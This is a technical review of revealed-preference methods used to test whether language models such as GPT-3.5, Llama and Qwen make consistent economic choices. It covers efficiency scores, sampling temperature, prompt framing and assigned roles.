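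If the score measures wasted income, the first model wasted about 5 percent of its budget. Echenique objects that waste implies a goal the agent could have reached for less money. Utility in the usual sense cannot be that goal, because no utility function fits choices that violate GARP. Nor can waste simply mean paying too much for the same bundles. In his example, an agent makes two purchases that cost 1 each and scores 0.8. Buying both bundles at the second set of prices would have cost 1.8, and that saving of 0.2 seems to match the score. But buying each bundle at the other's prices would have cost only 1.3, a saving of 0.7, or 35 percent.

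Polisson and Quah defend a more careful reading in terms of cost. If an agent scores 0.9, there is a utility function under which it could never have saved materially more than 10 percent of its spending in any task while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved utility function, there is also at least one task in which it could have saved very nearly 10 percent. The score therefore describes the agent's efficiency in its worst task, under the utility function most favorable to it.

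An agent can score 1 without having bought its bundles as cheaply as possible overall. Polisson and Quah describe an agent that buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), for a total of 10. It could have spent only 8 by buying each bundle on the other occasion. It still satisfies GARP and scores 1. The agent may have wanted more on the second occasion, as a family might during a holiday.

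Polisson and Quah conclude that they "do not see any interpretive difficulties" with the index. Echenique largely agrees with them about what a single score means and recommends their wording to applied researchers. So Llama's average of 0.953 means that in a typical run, the model spent about 5 percent more than it needed to on at least one choice, even under the most favorable utility function. It does not mean that the model lost 5 percent of all its points.

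Echenique also objects to using the score to rank agents, because an agent with less stable preferences can get a higher score. Interpreting the score as a cost does not resolve this objection. His example has four goods, with prices (2, 3, 1, 1) in the first period and (1, 1, 2, 3) in the second. One agent splits its first budget evenly between goods 1 and 2 and its second evenly between goods 3 and 4, and scores about 0.42. Another spends nearly all of its first budget on good 1 and nearly all of its second on good 3, and scores about 0.50. Echenique measures instability by the straight-line distance between an agent's two lists of budget shares. This distance is about 1 for the first agent and 1.41 for the second, so the second agent is less stable even though it scores higher.

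The example depends on that measure. Both agents moved nearly their whole budget to different goods, so someone who measured instability by the share of spending that moved would call them equally unstable. Echenique considers his measure reasonable but concedes that it is arbitrary, and he offers a second example that doesn't use it. Two agents share the same two sets of preferences. Over ten periods, one agent uses the second set once and the other uses it every other period, yet both score 0.8.

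The second example is more convincing and more relevant to language models. One odd answer in a run can lower the score as much as constant switching would. The Houtman-Maks index, which is the largest share of the choices that are consistent with each other, separates the two agents. It is 0.9 for the agent with one odd answer and 0.5 for the agent that keeps switching. Echenique recommends reporting several measures for this reason. The gap between the scores for Llama and Qwen, 0.953 and 0.980, shows which model's worst violations were more severe on average, but not which model was inconsistent more often.

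### When a score of 1 hides a violation

The score can also be exactly 1 when GARP fails. Suppose asset A returns 0.80 per point in two tasks, while asset B returns 0.50 in the first and 0.40 in the second. In the first task the agent puts all its points in A and gets (80, 0). In the second it puts half its points in each asset and gets (40, 20).

| Bundle | Cost in the first task | Cost in the second task |
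|---|---|---|
| (80, 0), chosen in the first task | 100 | 100 |
| (40, 20), chosen in the second task | 90 | 100 |

In the first task, the agent chose (80, 0) even though (40, 20) would have left 10 points unspent, which reveals a strict preference for (80, 0). In the second task, it chose (40, 20) when (80, 0) cost exactly the same. Together, these choices violate GARP. But shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, puts (80, 0) over budget in the second task and breaks the cycle, so the score is 1.

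Murphy and Banerjee (2015), in *A caveat for the application of the critical cost efficiency index*, call these cases cost efficient violations. They reviewed four studies, and in three of them most violations were of this kind. In a study like that, counting scores of 1 would greatly overstate how many participants satisfied the axioms. Murphy and Banerjee suggest designing experiments so that these cases are rarer or impossible.

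Andrews rules out such cases under conditions that include continuous random prices, choices that depend only on their own task, and budgets that are fixed or drawn independently of the prices. The proof uses the fact that a hidden violation needs a tie, in which a rejected bundle costs exactly as much as the chosen one. With two goods, the prices at which a bundle from one task would cost exactly the budget in another task form a line in the plane of all possible prices. A continuous random draw lands on a given line with probability zero. Without ties, every preference in a cycle is strict, so the cycle still holds at some fraction below 1, and the score must be below 1.

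The experiments on language models do not quite meet these conditions. Chen and colleagues rounded the rates of return to two decimals, so with 25 tasks per run, two tasks often share a rate. They also asked all the questions in one conversation, so an answer could depend on earlier prices. Neither departure is likely to have affected their main results much. A shared rate produces a tie only if the model puts everything in one asset, as in the example above. A model that divides its points in proportion to the returns never does this. Other ties would require a numerical coincidence. Ties are more likely when a model often puts everything in one asset, as GPT-3.5 did when it had to pick from a menu. Researchers can avoid the problem by checking GARP directly and reporting the pass rate next to the score.

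### More goods and more budgets

The budget tasks for language models have mostly used two goods and 25 budgets. Andrews suggests that GARP may be a stronger test in richer settings, but this depends on what the researcher adds, because extra goods tend to make the test weaker.

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, measure the share of all possible choices that satisfy GARP. In one example with two budgets, this share rises from 0.82 with two goods to about 0.95 with three. They prove that if the number of budgets stays fixed and prices keep varying enough, the share approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, so with enough goods almost any set of choices would pass.

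Every cycle of revealed preference has at least one link in which prices relative to the budget were higher on average in the task where the agent rejected a bundle than in the task where it bought that bundle. The agent could have afforded the bundle at those higher prices only if it contained a lot of the goods that were cheap there. Random choice often produces such a bundle when there are two goods, but with 20, spending is spread over so many goods that the bundle costs about as much as the average price would suggest, which is more than the agent's budget. Crawford and Tian compare this to a long series of coin flips, which rarely comes out far from half heads.

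The effect is large in practice. Using prices that vary about as much as in American grocery data, Crawford and Tian found that:

- with 10 budgets, more than 90 percent of possible choices pass once there are 9 goods;
- with 20 budgets, it takes 13 goods to reach that level;
- with 50 budgets, 95 percent pass at 20 goods.

They also simulated a 25-budget experiment that is commonly run with people and draws prices much as Chen and colleagues did. With 20 goods, 60 percent of possible choices would pass, compared with about 0.1 percent in the two-good tasks that GPT-3.5 faced. A score of 1 from a 20-good version would therefore be much weaker evidence against random choice.

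Researchers can recover some of this power by using prices that vary less, so that the budget lines cross more often, or by testing a more demanding theory. With 24 goods and 10 budgets, practically every possible set of choices satisfies GARP, but only about 7 percent also satisfy it within each of six groups of four goods. An agent that fails this stricter test may still have stable preferences that do not divide into those groups.

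These calculations concern possible choices, but a real agent may find 20 goods harder than two. A model that reliably applies a formula to two rates of return could make mistakes with a long list of prices. Experimenters have added goods to make the task harder for people. So a model's failures with many goods would be informative, but its passes would show little unless the number of budgets also grew.

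With enough budgets, a pass rules out much more than random choice. Gauthier and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices change smoothly with prices and the budgets are a random sample, then any rule that fits enough of its choices must be close to the agent's real rule across that range of budgets. An agent whose real rule is far from every stable set of preferences will therefore almost certainly fail a long enough test. The number of budgets needed depends on how sharply choices can change with prices, which researchers rarely know. Language models may not meet the smoothness condition at all. GPT-3.5 gave round-number divisions in its sample answers, such as 75/25 and 80/20, and an agent that sticks to round numbers has to jump from one to the next as prices change. The guarantee also covers only budgets from the same distribution, presented in the same way.

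## Sampling temperature and random choice

A higher temperature makes a language model's answers more random, but in the published experiments it hardly reduces the consistency of the model's choices, as measured by the efficiency score. This is weaker evidence of stable preferences than it looks, because small random errors barely lower the score.

### Scores between temperature 0 and 1

Chen and colleagues ran their main experiment on GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 in 2023 and repeated it at 0.5 and 1. The average scores stayed about the same in all four domains. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at temperatures from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They found no significant effect of temperature on any model's score in the risk or social domain.

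The result is less precise for the two small models, Llama and Qwen. Wang and colleagues chose a sample size to detect a difference of 0.01, based on how much GPT-3.5's scores had varied. The small models scored lower on average, so their scores probably varied more, and the study could have missed a change of 0.01.

GPT-3.5's main experiment ran at temperature 0, so random sampling cannot have caused its GARP violations. Llama averaged 0.953 in the risk domain at its default temperature of 0.6 and did no better at 0, so most of its inconsistency must come from how its token scores change from one task to the next.

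GPT-3.5 also gave more invalid answers at the higher temperature, 9.8 percent at temperature 1 compared with 4.7 percent at temperature 0.5. Chen and colleagues left these answers out of the scores. If these rates apply to single answers, a run at temperature 1 lost two or three of its 25 choices on average, which may have raised its score but cannot have lowered it.

Because of these exclusions, some of the added randomness may not affect the score. As the temperature rises without limit, every token becomes equally likely, and very few tokens are numbers between 0 and 100. An extremely high temperature therefore produces gibberish, which a researcher would discard, rather than the random allocations that economists use as a benchmark.

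The preferences that Chen and colleagues estimated from GPT-3.5's choices did spread out. The table gives the average ρ, the willingness to give up one good for the other, with its standard deviation across runs in parentheses.

| Domain | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.486 (0.072) | 0.477 (0.128) | 0.479 (0.112) |
| Time | 0.468 (0.072) | 0.463 (0.102) | 0.460 (0.093) |
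| Social | 0.525 (0.047) | 0.519 (0.072) | 0.521 (0.069) |
| Food | 0.491 (0.024) | 0.491 (0.038) | 0.488 (0.044) |

None of the averages changed significantly, but the standard deviations were about 30 to 80 percent higher than at temperature 0. In three domains the spread was slightly larger at 0.5 than at 1. That could be chance, or it could be because Chen and colleagues also excluded runs that scored below 0.95 when they estimated preferences. Even at temperature 1, the spread was far smaller than among people, for whom the standard deviation of ρ was 0.295 in the time domain and above 3 in each of the other domains.

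### Why small errors barely lower the score

An agent that means to spend 50 of its 100 points on each of two goods, but misses by 5, can violate GARP and still score 0.995. Suppose that at prices (1, 1.1) it spends 45 points on the first good and 55 on the second, which buys the bundle (45, 50). At prices (1.1, 1) it spends 55 on the first and 45 on the second, which buys (50, 45). Each bundle would have cost 99.5 points at the prices where the agent chose the other, so each is strictly revealed preferred to the other.

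When prices differ more, the agent can make larger errors without any violation. Suppose the prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1), and the agent spends d points too few on the cheaper good both times. In each task, the bundle from the other task would have cost

(50 + d)/2 + 2(50 − d) = 125 − 1.5d.

This is less than 100 only if d is more than about 17. An error of 20 points in both tasks gives a cost of 95 and a score of 0.95.

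Errors of a given size can only do limited damage, whatever the prices and however many tasks there are. An agent that aims for an even split behaves as if it were maximizing x₁ × x₂. If it spends 50 + d points on one good and 50 − d on the other, it gets

x₁ × x₂ = (2500 − d²) / (p₁p₂).

An even split of a smaller budget B gives a utility of (B/2)² / (p₁p₂), which equals the utility of the agent's bundle when B = 100 × √(1 − (d/50)²). The agent's bundle is therefore at least as good as any bundle that costs less than B, so the run's score is at least B/100, where B is calculated from the largest error d in the run.

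| Largest error in any task, in points | Lowest possible score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.980 |
| 15 | 0.954 |
| 20 | 0.917 |
| 25 | 0.866 |

Near the best bundle, moving a few points from one good to the other hardly changes utility. The possible loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so halving the error cuts the possible loss to about a quarter. An agent could miss its target by up to 15 points in every task and still score above Varian's critical value of 0.95.

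The same calculation works for an agent that divides its points in proportion to the rates of return, which is close to what GPT-3.5 did. With the rates in Chen and colleagues' experiment, errors of up to 5 points would leave the agent's score at 0.989 or higher. If temperature 1 moves most of a model's allocations by only a few points, its score should hardly change.

Other measures would detect this noise more easily. One is the share of runs that satisfy GARP, since the agent that missed by 5 points violated the axiom. A more direct method is to ask the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary.

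### Token sampling as random utility

Economists have a standard model for choices that are partly random. In a random utility model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the agent picks the option with the highest total. Buchanan and Foster showed in July 2026 that sampling a single token is mathematically equivalent to this. If uᵢ is the model's score for token i (its "logit") and τ is the temperature, the software draws token i with probability

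P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This formula is called the softmax. It gives exactly the same probabilities as picking the token with the highest value of

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ,

where the shocks εᵢ are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. A Gumbel shock is below z with probability exp(−exp(−z)).

To see why, hold εᵢ fixed. Token i wins if every other shock εⱼ is below εᵢ + (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ. Multiplying the probabilities of these events, averaging over εᵢ and substituting t = exp(−εᵢ) gives

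∫₀^∞ exp(−Kt) dt = 1/K, with K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ),

and 1/K is the softmax probability. The temperature is therefore the size of the noise. Economists who study people have to infer the fixed part of utility from choices, but a researcher can read the logits of an open-weight model directly.

The equivalence alone is not evidence of stable preferences, because it holds for any logits. A model whose logits for options A and B changed arbitrarily from prompt to prompt would still fit the formula. The logits always rank the options within one prompt, but the ranking may change between prompts. Buchanan and Foster devised six tests to check whether it does.

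Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each prompt described two portfolios by expected return and standard deviation, and the model had to answer with one letter. They asked every question in a new session at temperature 1. For the open-weight models, they got the probability of each answer from the logits. For most of the proprietary models' tests, they estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times. A perfect score on each test is 1.

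| Test | What it requires | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the offered letters | 0.758 (Llama-3.1-70B) | 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios have the same probability | 0.000 (three models) | 0.836 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk is more likely | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | Rankings from separate pairs form no cycle | 0.857 (Claude Haiku 4.5) | 1.000 |
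| Continuity | The odds pass through even as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 (Gemma 4 31B) | 0.920 (Llama-3.1-8B) |

The models were close to perfect on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity, and weak on reflexivity and independence. Some of this contrast arises because the first three tests are less strict. They depend only on which option is more likely, so a probability of 51 percent counts as much as 99 percent. Buchanan and Foster also first averaged the logit gaps over both orders of the options, which removes any constant preference for a position.

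Reflexivity and independence depend on the exact odds, so they are much harder to satisfy. A model that always chose between the letters with equal probability would get a perfect result on both. Llama-3.1-8B had the best results on these two tests and the weakest response to differences between portfolios, about a fortieth as strong as Gemma 4's. When Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B to follow the same preferences with increasing strength, the result on independence fell from 0.948 to 0.496. A low result can therefore come from strong preferences that vary in strength, even if the model's ranking of the options never changes.

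Position changed actual choices when the options were close in value. Buchanan and Foster swapped the order of the two portfolios and counted how often the open-weight models kept preferring the answer in the same position, which means position had decided the choice. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14 percent of pairs that involved a tradeoff, and in 42 percent of pairs that were about equally good by the model's own estimated preferences.

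Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using the formula

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a higher β means more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. They could also train Llama-3.1-8B to have a chosen β, and it kept close to that value on new portfolios. But the untrained model's estimate fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the same choices appeared in a more compact layout. It is hard to call a risk attitude stable if it nearly disappears when the layout changes.

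A model with near-perfect transitivity can also produce cycles in a list of sampled choices. Suppose a model ranks A above B above C and picks the higher-ranked option 80 percent of the time in each pair. Its transitivity result is perfect, but if a researcher samples one answer for each pair, the three answers form a cycle 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 for one direction, plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 for the other). At temperature 0 the cycles would disappear. Temperature can therefore matter a great deal for choices between a few separate options, where an answer can't be only slightly off.

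Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, estimated a measure that responds to this kind of randomness. The measure, α, is 0 for an agent that chooses at random and grows without limit as the agent more reliably picks the option with the highest expected utility. If a model chose by producing a single token, and the logit of each option's token was proportional to that option's expected utility, doubling the temperature would halve α. Helzner varied the temperature for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks, sorting insurance claims and betting on urns with unknown contents. The data supported an effect of temperature in two of the four model-task combinations. Helzner presents the experiment as an illustration of the method, not a finding about the models, but it shows that temperature can affect how closely choices follow a standard even if efficiency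 scores stay flat.

### From one token to a written allocation

The random utility result covers choices of a single token. The standard budget tasks come fairly close to this, since both research groups asked for the numbers of points without any explanation. A model that reasons first may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before it states an allocation, and the software draws fresh noise for each one.

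*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives the probability of a whole text as the product of the softmax probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. The probability of answering "60 points" is the sum of the probabilities of all possible texts that end in that answer, so no single logit corresponds to the utility of 60 points. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

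Lowering the temperature in a one-token choice always favors the option that was already the most likely, but with a longer answer it can favor a different one. Suppose a model can begin its reasoning in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at temperature 1. The first opening always leads to 80 points for asset A, and the other two always lead to 50. The model then answers 50 with probability 0.6 at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 it always takes the first opening and answers 80. Under the random utility formula, lowering the temperature could not change the model's most likely answer.

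Hydari and Iqbal describe how a small difference early in a text can grow, because each token becomes part of the context for the next. A model that happens to start with "To be safe" may reach a different allocation from one that starts with "To maximize the return". The resulting error could be large, and the calculation that small errors lower the score only slightly would then no longer apply.

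Buchanan and Foster limit their claim to a model's default preferences before it reasons. They also had four small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, explain their reasoning before choosing. All four then responded more strongly to differences between portfolios. But the estimated bias toward a position also grew stronger in every model, and in one it switched from the first position to the second. Estimated risk aversion fell by more than 40 percent in two models and rose by about a quarter in the other two. For these models, at least, the preferences measured from a single token poorly predicted the choices made after reasoning.

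### One run or the whole distribution

Revealed preference theory assumes a single agent that chooses from a series of budgets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that tests of language models treat the prompt as the budget and the generated text as the bundle, which leaves open how well the theory applies and, in particular, what should count as the agent.

The run is one candidate. Software usually produces random draws from a starting number called a seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that fixing the seed, model, prompt and computing conditions also fixes the output. A run is then a definite list of choices that either satisfies GARP or does not.

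The other candidate is the model's whole distribution of answers, from which each run is one sample. GARP does not apply directly to a distribution, because a distribution contains many possible choices for the same budget. A researcher can test samples from it with GARP, or use a theory of random choice, as Buchanan and Foster did.

The two candidates can give opposite results. Imagine a model that decides at random, with equal probability, at the start of each run whether to put everything in asset A or everything in asset B, and then sticks to that rule. Every run scores exactly 1. Suppose a researcher takes each answer from a different run. In one task, A returns $0.50 per point and B returns $0.80, and the answer comes from a run that always buys A. In another, the rates are reversed, and the answer comes from a run that always buys B.

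| Bundle | Cost in the first task | Cost in the second task |
|---|---|---|
| (50, 0), chosen in the first task | 100 | 62.5 |
| (0, 50), chosen in the second task | 62.5 | 100 |

Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, and the efficiency score is 0.625. The model's choices resemble those of a group of people who are each consistent but want different things.

Keeping earlier answers in the conversation can produce this pattern even if the model has no fixed rule. Each token is sampled with new noise, but the sampled tokens stay in the context, so if the model keeps copying its first answer, one random draw can have the same effect as a lasting preference. When every task starts a new conversation, a high score requires answers from separate draws to agree.

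Chen and colleagues came closest to such a test when they built synthetic agents from different GPT-3.5 runs. These agents passed nearly as often as the real runs, so GPT-3.5 was clearly not like the model with two rules. But their choices came from the main experiment, where sampling added no variation and the conversations contained earlier answers. Repeating the comparison at temperature 1, with a new conversation for each task, would be a stricter test of whether the model has one set of preferences or several.

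Whether to score single runs or the whole distribution of runs depends on how people use the model. Someone who plans a month's spending in one long conversation needs that run to be consistent. High scores for single runs give little assurance to a company that starts a new conversation for each purchase, because its purchases are drawn from the whole distribution.

Wang and colleagues recommend using the default temperature and fixing the seed so that others can reproduce the results. But repeating a run with the same seed and prompts mostly reproduces one sample. To learn about the distribution, a researcher has to vary the seed while keeping the budgets the same. Hydari and Iqbal list causes of variation other than sampling, such as model updates and the way a provider groups requests for processing, which can change the token probabilities before a token is drawn. Even at temperature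 0, a model that runs on a provider's servers may give different answers to the same prompt.

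## Prompt wording, answer format and assigned roles

Rewording a budget task can lower a model's efficiency score far more than raising the temperature does, even when the budget stays the same. Chen and colleagues found this with GPT-3.5 in 2023, both when they stated the prices differently and when they replaced the free choice with a menu. Giving the model a role, such as a mathematician or an elderly person, did not change the score in two experiments. It seemed to change the score greatly in a third, but the figures from that experiment contradict each other. Each score comes from runs with a single wording, so it doesn't show whether the model would make the same choices under another wording.

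### The same budgets in different words

In the standard investment task, the prompt for GPT-3.5 might state that every 1 point in asset A returns 0.80 dollars and every 1 point in asset B returns 0.20 dollars. In the price framing condition, the prompt would instead state that every 1.25 points in A returns 1 dollar and every 5 points in B returns 1 dollar. Both prompts describe the same budget. Chen and colleagues rounded the new numbers to two decimals, which changed each price by at most half a percent.

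In another condition, the model chose from 11 options, each a pair of payoffs such as ($72, $2). The options ran from all points in B to all points in A, in steps of 10 points. The prompt no longer mentioned points or prices and asked only which option was best.

| Domain | Standard wording, average score | Points per unit, average score | Eleven options, average score | Points per unit, demand correlation | Eleven options, demand correlation |
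|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 | −0.053 | −0.589 |
| Time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 | −0.116 | −0.497 |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 | 0.267 | −0.519 |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 | −0.499 | −0.533 |

Scores varied widely around the averages. With points per unit, 34 percent of risk runs scored below 0.9, as did 48 percent of time runs, 88 percent of social runs and 49 percent of food runs. The social average of 0.698 is slightly below the average of about 0.72 for agents that choose at random.

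The demand correlations are between relative amounts and relative prices, and under the standard wording they were all below −0.95. Random choice gives roughly −0.4, so a model with a correlation near zero must have tended to put more points into the more expensive good, rather than ignoring prices.

People's scores fell much less than GPT-3.5's. Stating prices in points per unit lowered the human score, averaged over the four domains, by 0.027 and GPT-3.5's by 0.154. The menu lowered the human score by 0.009 and GPT-3.5's by 0.147, though the human drop was not statistically significant in the pooled data. Each person saw only one version, so the human figures compare groups and don't show how consistent any one person would have been across versions.

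The coarse menu cannot explain GPT-3.5's drop. Limiting an agent to steps of 10 points moves its choice at most 5 points from the division it prefers. If the agent divides its points in proportion to the rates of return, as GPT-3.5 roughly did, errors of that size leave its score at 0.989 or higher.

Misunderstanding the task is not an obvious explanation either. Chen and colleagues asked comprehension questions in every condition and found no mistakes in 25 trials of each. For example, GPT-3.5 worked out that 90 points at 1.25 points per dollar return 72 dollars. But it wrote out the calculation in those answers, whereas the budget tasks asked only for the number of points. It may have been able to convert the prices when it wrote out the steps, but not when it had to answer at once.

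### Whether common phrases explain the drop

Chen and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on common text patterns when a task is unfamiliar. Phrases such as "50-50 split" and "equal split" are common in writing about dividing things, so prices stated in an unfamiliar way might trigger a midpoint answer. A list of options might trigger "all or nothing", which would explain a tendency to pick the first or last one. They call these ideas speculative and did not test them.

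The conjecture does not fully explain the low scores, because an agent that always splits its points equally, or always puts everything in the asset with the higher rate, scores 1. The score falls only if the agent mixes patterns or applies them badly. Suppose the rates are 0.80 for A and 0.40 for B, and the agent puts all 100 points in B, which gives the bundle (0, 40). In a second task the rates are 0.60 and 0.50, and it puts everything in A, which gives (60, 0). The second bundle would have cost 75 points in the first task, and the first would have cost 80 points in the second. The score is 0.8, even though the agent chose the asset with the lower rate only in the first task.

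For the points-per-unit wording, the demand correlations are evidence against the midpoint explanation. An agent that always split its points equally would have a correlation of −1. Random errors could move this toward −0.4, but they could not produce GPT-3.5's near-zero correlations for risk and time or its positive correlation for social choices.

A simpler possibility is that the model kept giving more points to whichever asset had the larger number next to it. A larger number means a better return under the standard wording but a higher price under the new wording. If the model divided its points in proportion to the new numbers, it would get equal payoffs from both assets, and demand would not respond to relative prices. Following that rule every time would also produce a score of 1, so GPT-3.5 must have followed it only sometimes, if at all.

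Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- **Count the answers.** The text-pattern conjecture predicts a surge of exact 50/50 splits under the new price wording. The larger-number explanation predicts more points for the more expensive good.
- **Shuffle the menu.** The first and last options were also the all-or-nothing allocations, so a preference for extreme allocations looks the same as a preference for the ends of a list. In a random order, the two would come apart.
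- **Use familiar words for the same price.** "Meat costs 1.25 points per kilogram" also states points per unit, but it reads like a shop label. If unfamiliarity is the problem, this wording should do better.
- **Ask for the conversion first.** If the score recovers when the model writes down the return per point before choosing, it was probably failing to convert the prices.

A researcher could test this more directly with an open-weight model by reading the probability of the answer "50" under each wording. If the training text were also public, the researcher could check whether that probability is higher for wordings that rarely appear in the text.

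The food results give the conjecture only weak support. Prices per kilogram are common in ordinary writing, and under the new wording demand still responded to prices most in the food domain. But the average score for food was no higher than for risk.

### Prompt effects in later models

By 2025, the menu problem had disappeared in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 but remained in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two smaller models also scored lower when all 25 tasks came in one prompt. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the points-per-unit test, so their results don't show whether newer models still have that difficulty.

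Multiplying all the rates of return by 10, 100 or 1,000, which leaves relative prices unchanged, also lowered Qwen's average score in the risk domain, from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802 respectively. A person might reasonably take fewer risks with thousands of dollars than with tens, but stable preferences would still produce a score of 1 at any one scale. The lower scores therefore suggest that Qwen chose less consistently when the numbers were larger.

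The instructions also differed. Chen and colleagues told the model to choose the solutions it liked most, while Wang and colleagues, in the risk task, told it to choose solutions that "maximize your payoff". This wording could raise a model's score, since putting everything in the asset with the higher return maximizes the expected payoff and always scores 1. The effect seems to have been small, at least for GPT-4o, whose score fell by only 0.004 when Wang and colleagues restored the original instruction and removed the rule about payment.

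Newer experiments that don't use budgets have also found framing effects. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) had models choose between pairs of hotel rooms and found that their choices were highly sensitive to positive descriptions of a room's features. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) had six models estimate a person's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels in more than one way. If a model estimates that someone would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that the person would be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus $50. The estimates often disagreed, and by enough that no single utility function could summarize them.

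### Roles that leave the score unchanged

Chen and colleagues also replaced the role assigned in the first line of GPT-3.5's prompt, "a human decision maker", with one of eight demographic descriptions: female, male, young child, elderly, elementary school education, college education, Asian, or African American. None significantly changed the efficiency score.

The descriptions hardly changed the choices either. The estimated weight on money today was 0.505 for the young child and 0.504 for the elderly person, compared with 0.504 without a description. In the risk domain, the weight on the larger payoff stayed between 0.509 and 0.514 for all eight descriptions. Chen and colleagues find this reassuring, because it suggests that the quality of the model's decisions does not depend on the user's demographic group. But because the preferences hardly changed, their experiment could not show whether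 a model stays consistent when a role does change its preferences.

Wang and colleagues tested the same eight descriptions and six occupations on four newer models. The occupation prompts were longer, and the one for a mathematician listed core tasks such as publishing research and extra tasks such as designing encryption systems. None of the 112 comparisons with the standard prompt (14 roles, four models and two domains) showed a significant difference in efficiency scores.

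The same roles did change behavior in other experiments. Wang and colleagues had the models play four games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split money with another, and the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the split. Roles significantly changed the models' choices in 35.7 percent of comparisons. The share was 48.3 percent for occupations and 26.3 percent for demographic descriptions.

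These results are compatible, because a role can change what a model prefers without making its choices less consistent. An agent that becomes more generous in every task can still score 1. However, Wang and colleagues did not report whether the roles also changed the models' allocations in the budget tasks. As with GPT-3.5, the scores may have stayed the same because the choices did not change.

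### Wen's expert roles

Wen reported the opposite in 2025: expert roles made agents much less consistent. All the agents ran on o1-mini, and each agent's setup text gave it a role. The biotechnology expert was told to emphasize safety standards, ethical compliance and research priorities. The economist was told to reason from utility maximization, game theory and cost-benefit analysis. A basic agent had no specialty. Each agent divided 100 points between two products in 25 tasks, and Wen repeated this 100 times.

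| Agent | GARP violations | Average score | Demand correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, one set of runs | 99 | 0.916 | −0.459 |
| Basic, another set of runs | 70 | 0.850 | −0.770 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 | −0.175 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 | −0.369 |

Wen calls this a "rationality shift", in which an agent follows the rules of its specialty and chooses less consistently overall. The scores for the expert roles are lower, but the violation counts don't show the same pattern. The biotechnology expert had fewer violations than one set of basic agents and more than the other.

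The counts and scores also seem incompatible. If the biotechnology expert had 88 violations in total, at least 12 of its 100 runs had none and scored 1. The other 88 runs would then have to average less than 0.01 to bring the overall average down to 0.127. This is impossible on budgets like those of Chen and colleagues. Each good's price varies by at most a factor of ten, so any bundle costs at least a tenth of the budget in every task, and the score cannot fall below 0.1. Similarly, Wen's row for GPT-3.5 lists 3 violations and an average of 0.873, but with at least 97 perfect runs the average could not be below 0.97. The figures could be compatible if the counts are averages per run or if some budgets had much more extreme prices, but the paper reports neither.

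Even the economist role's score of 0.298 is far below 0.72, the average for random choice on the standard budgets. An agent would have to choose very badly to score so low, for instance by regularly buying the more expensive good. An error in the calculation could also produce such a low score, as with the software that used returns as prices.

If the difference is real, the experiment's design might explain part of it. Wen's roles told the agents what to prioritize, whereas most of the others only described a person. Wen also says each round began in a new conversation. If a round means a single task, the agents could not see their earlier answers and continue the pattern, as the models in the other two experiments could. o1-mini also reasons before it answers, which gives a role more opportunity to influence the choice. Researchers could test these explanations by giving one model both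 kinds of role on the same budgets, with and without its earlier answers in view.

Until someone does, Wang and colleagues' results are stronger evidence than Wen's, at least for roles that only describe a person. Andrews cites Wen's finding without questioning it, but Wen's scores are too implausible to support a general claim that expert roles make models inconsistent.

### Perfect scores under two different wordings

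An efficiency score measures consistency only among the choices used to calculate it. In the experiments so far, the choices behind each score all came from prompts with the same wording, so a model could score 1 under each of two wordings and still make different choices under one than under the other.

Suppose a model always divides its points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt, whatever they mean. In the first task, each point returns 0.60 dollars in A or 0.15 dollars in B. The model puts 80 points in A and 20 in B and gets the bundle (48, 3). The second task instead gives points per dollar, 1 for A and 9 for B. The model now puts 10 points in A and 90 in B and gets (10, 10).

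| Bundle | Cost in the first task | Cost in the second task |
|---|---|---|
| (48, 3), chosen in the first task | 100 | 75 |
| (10, 10), chosen in the second task | 83.3 | 100 |

Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, and the two choices together score 0.833. Any number of tasks given only in the first wording would score 1, because the rule then maximizes √x₁ + √x₂. The same is true of the second wording, where the rule equalizes the payoffs. The model's preferences are stable under each wording but differ between the two, so anyone who controls the wording can influence what it buys.

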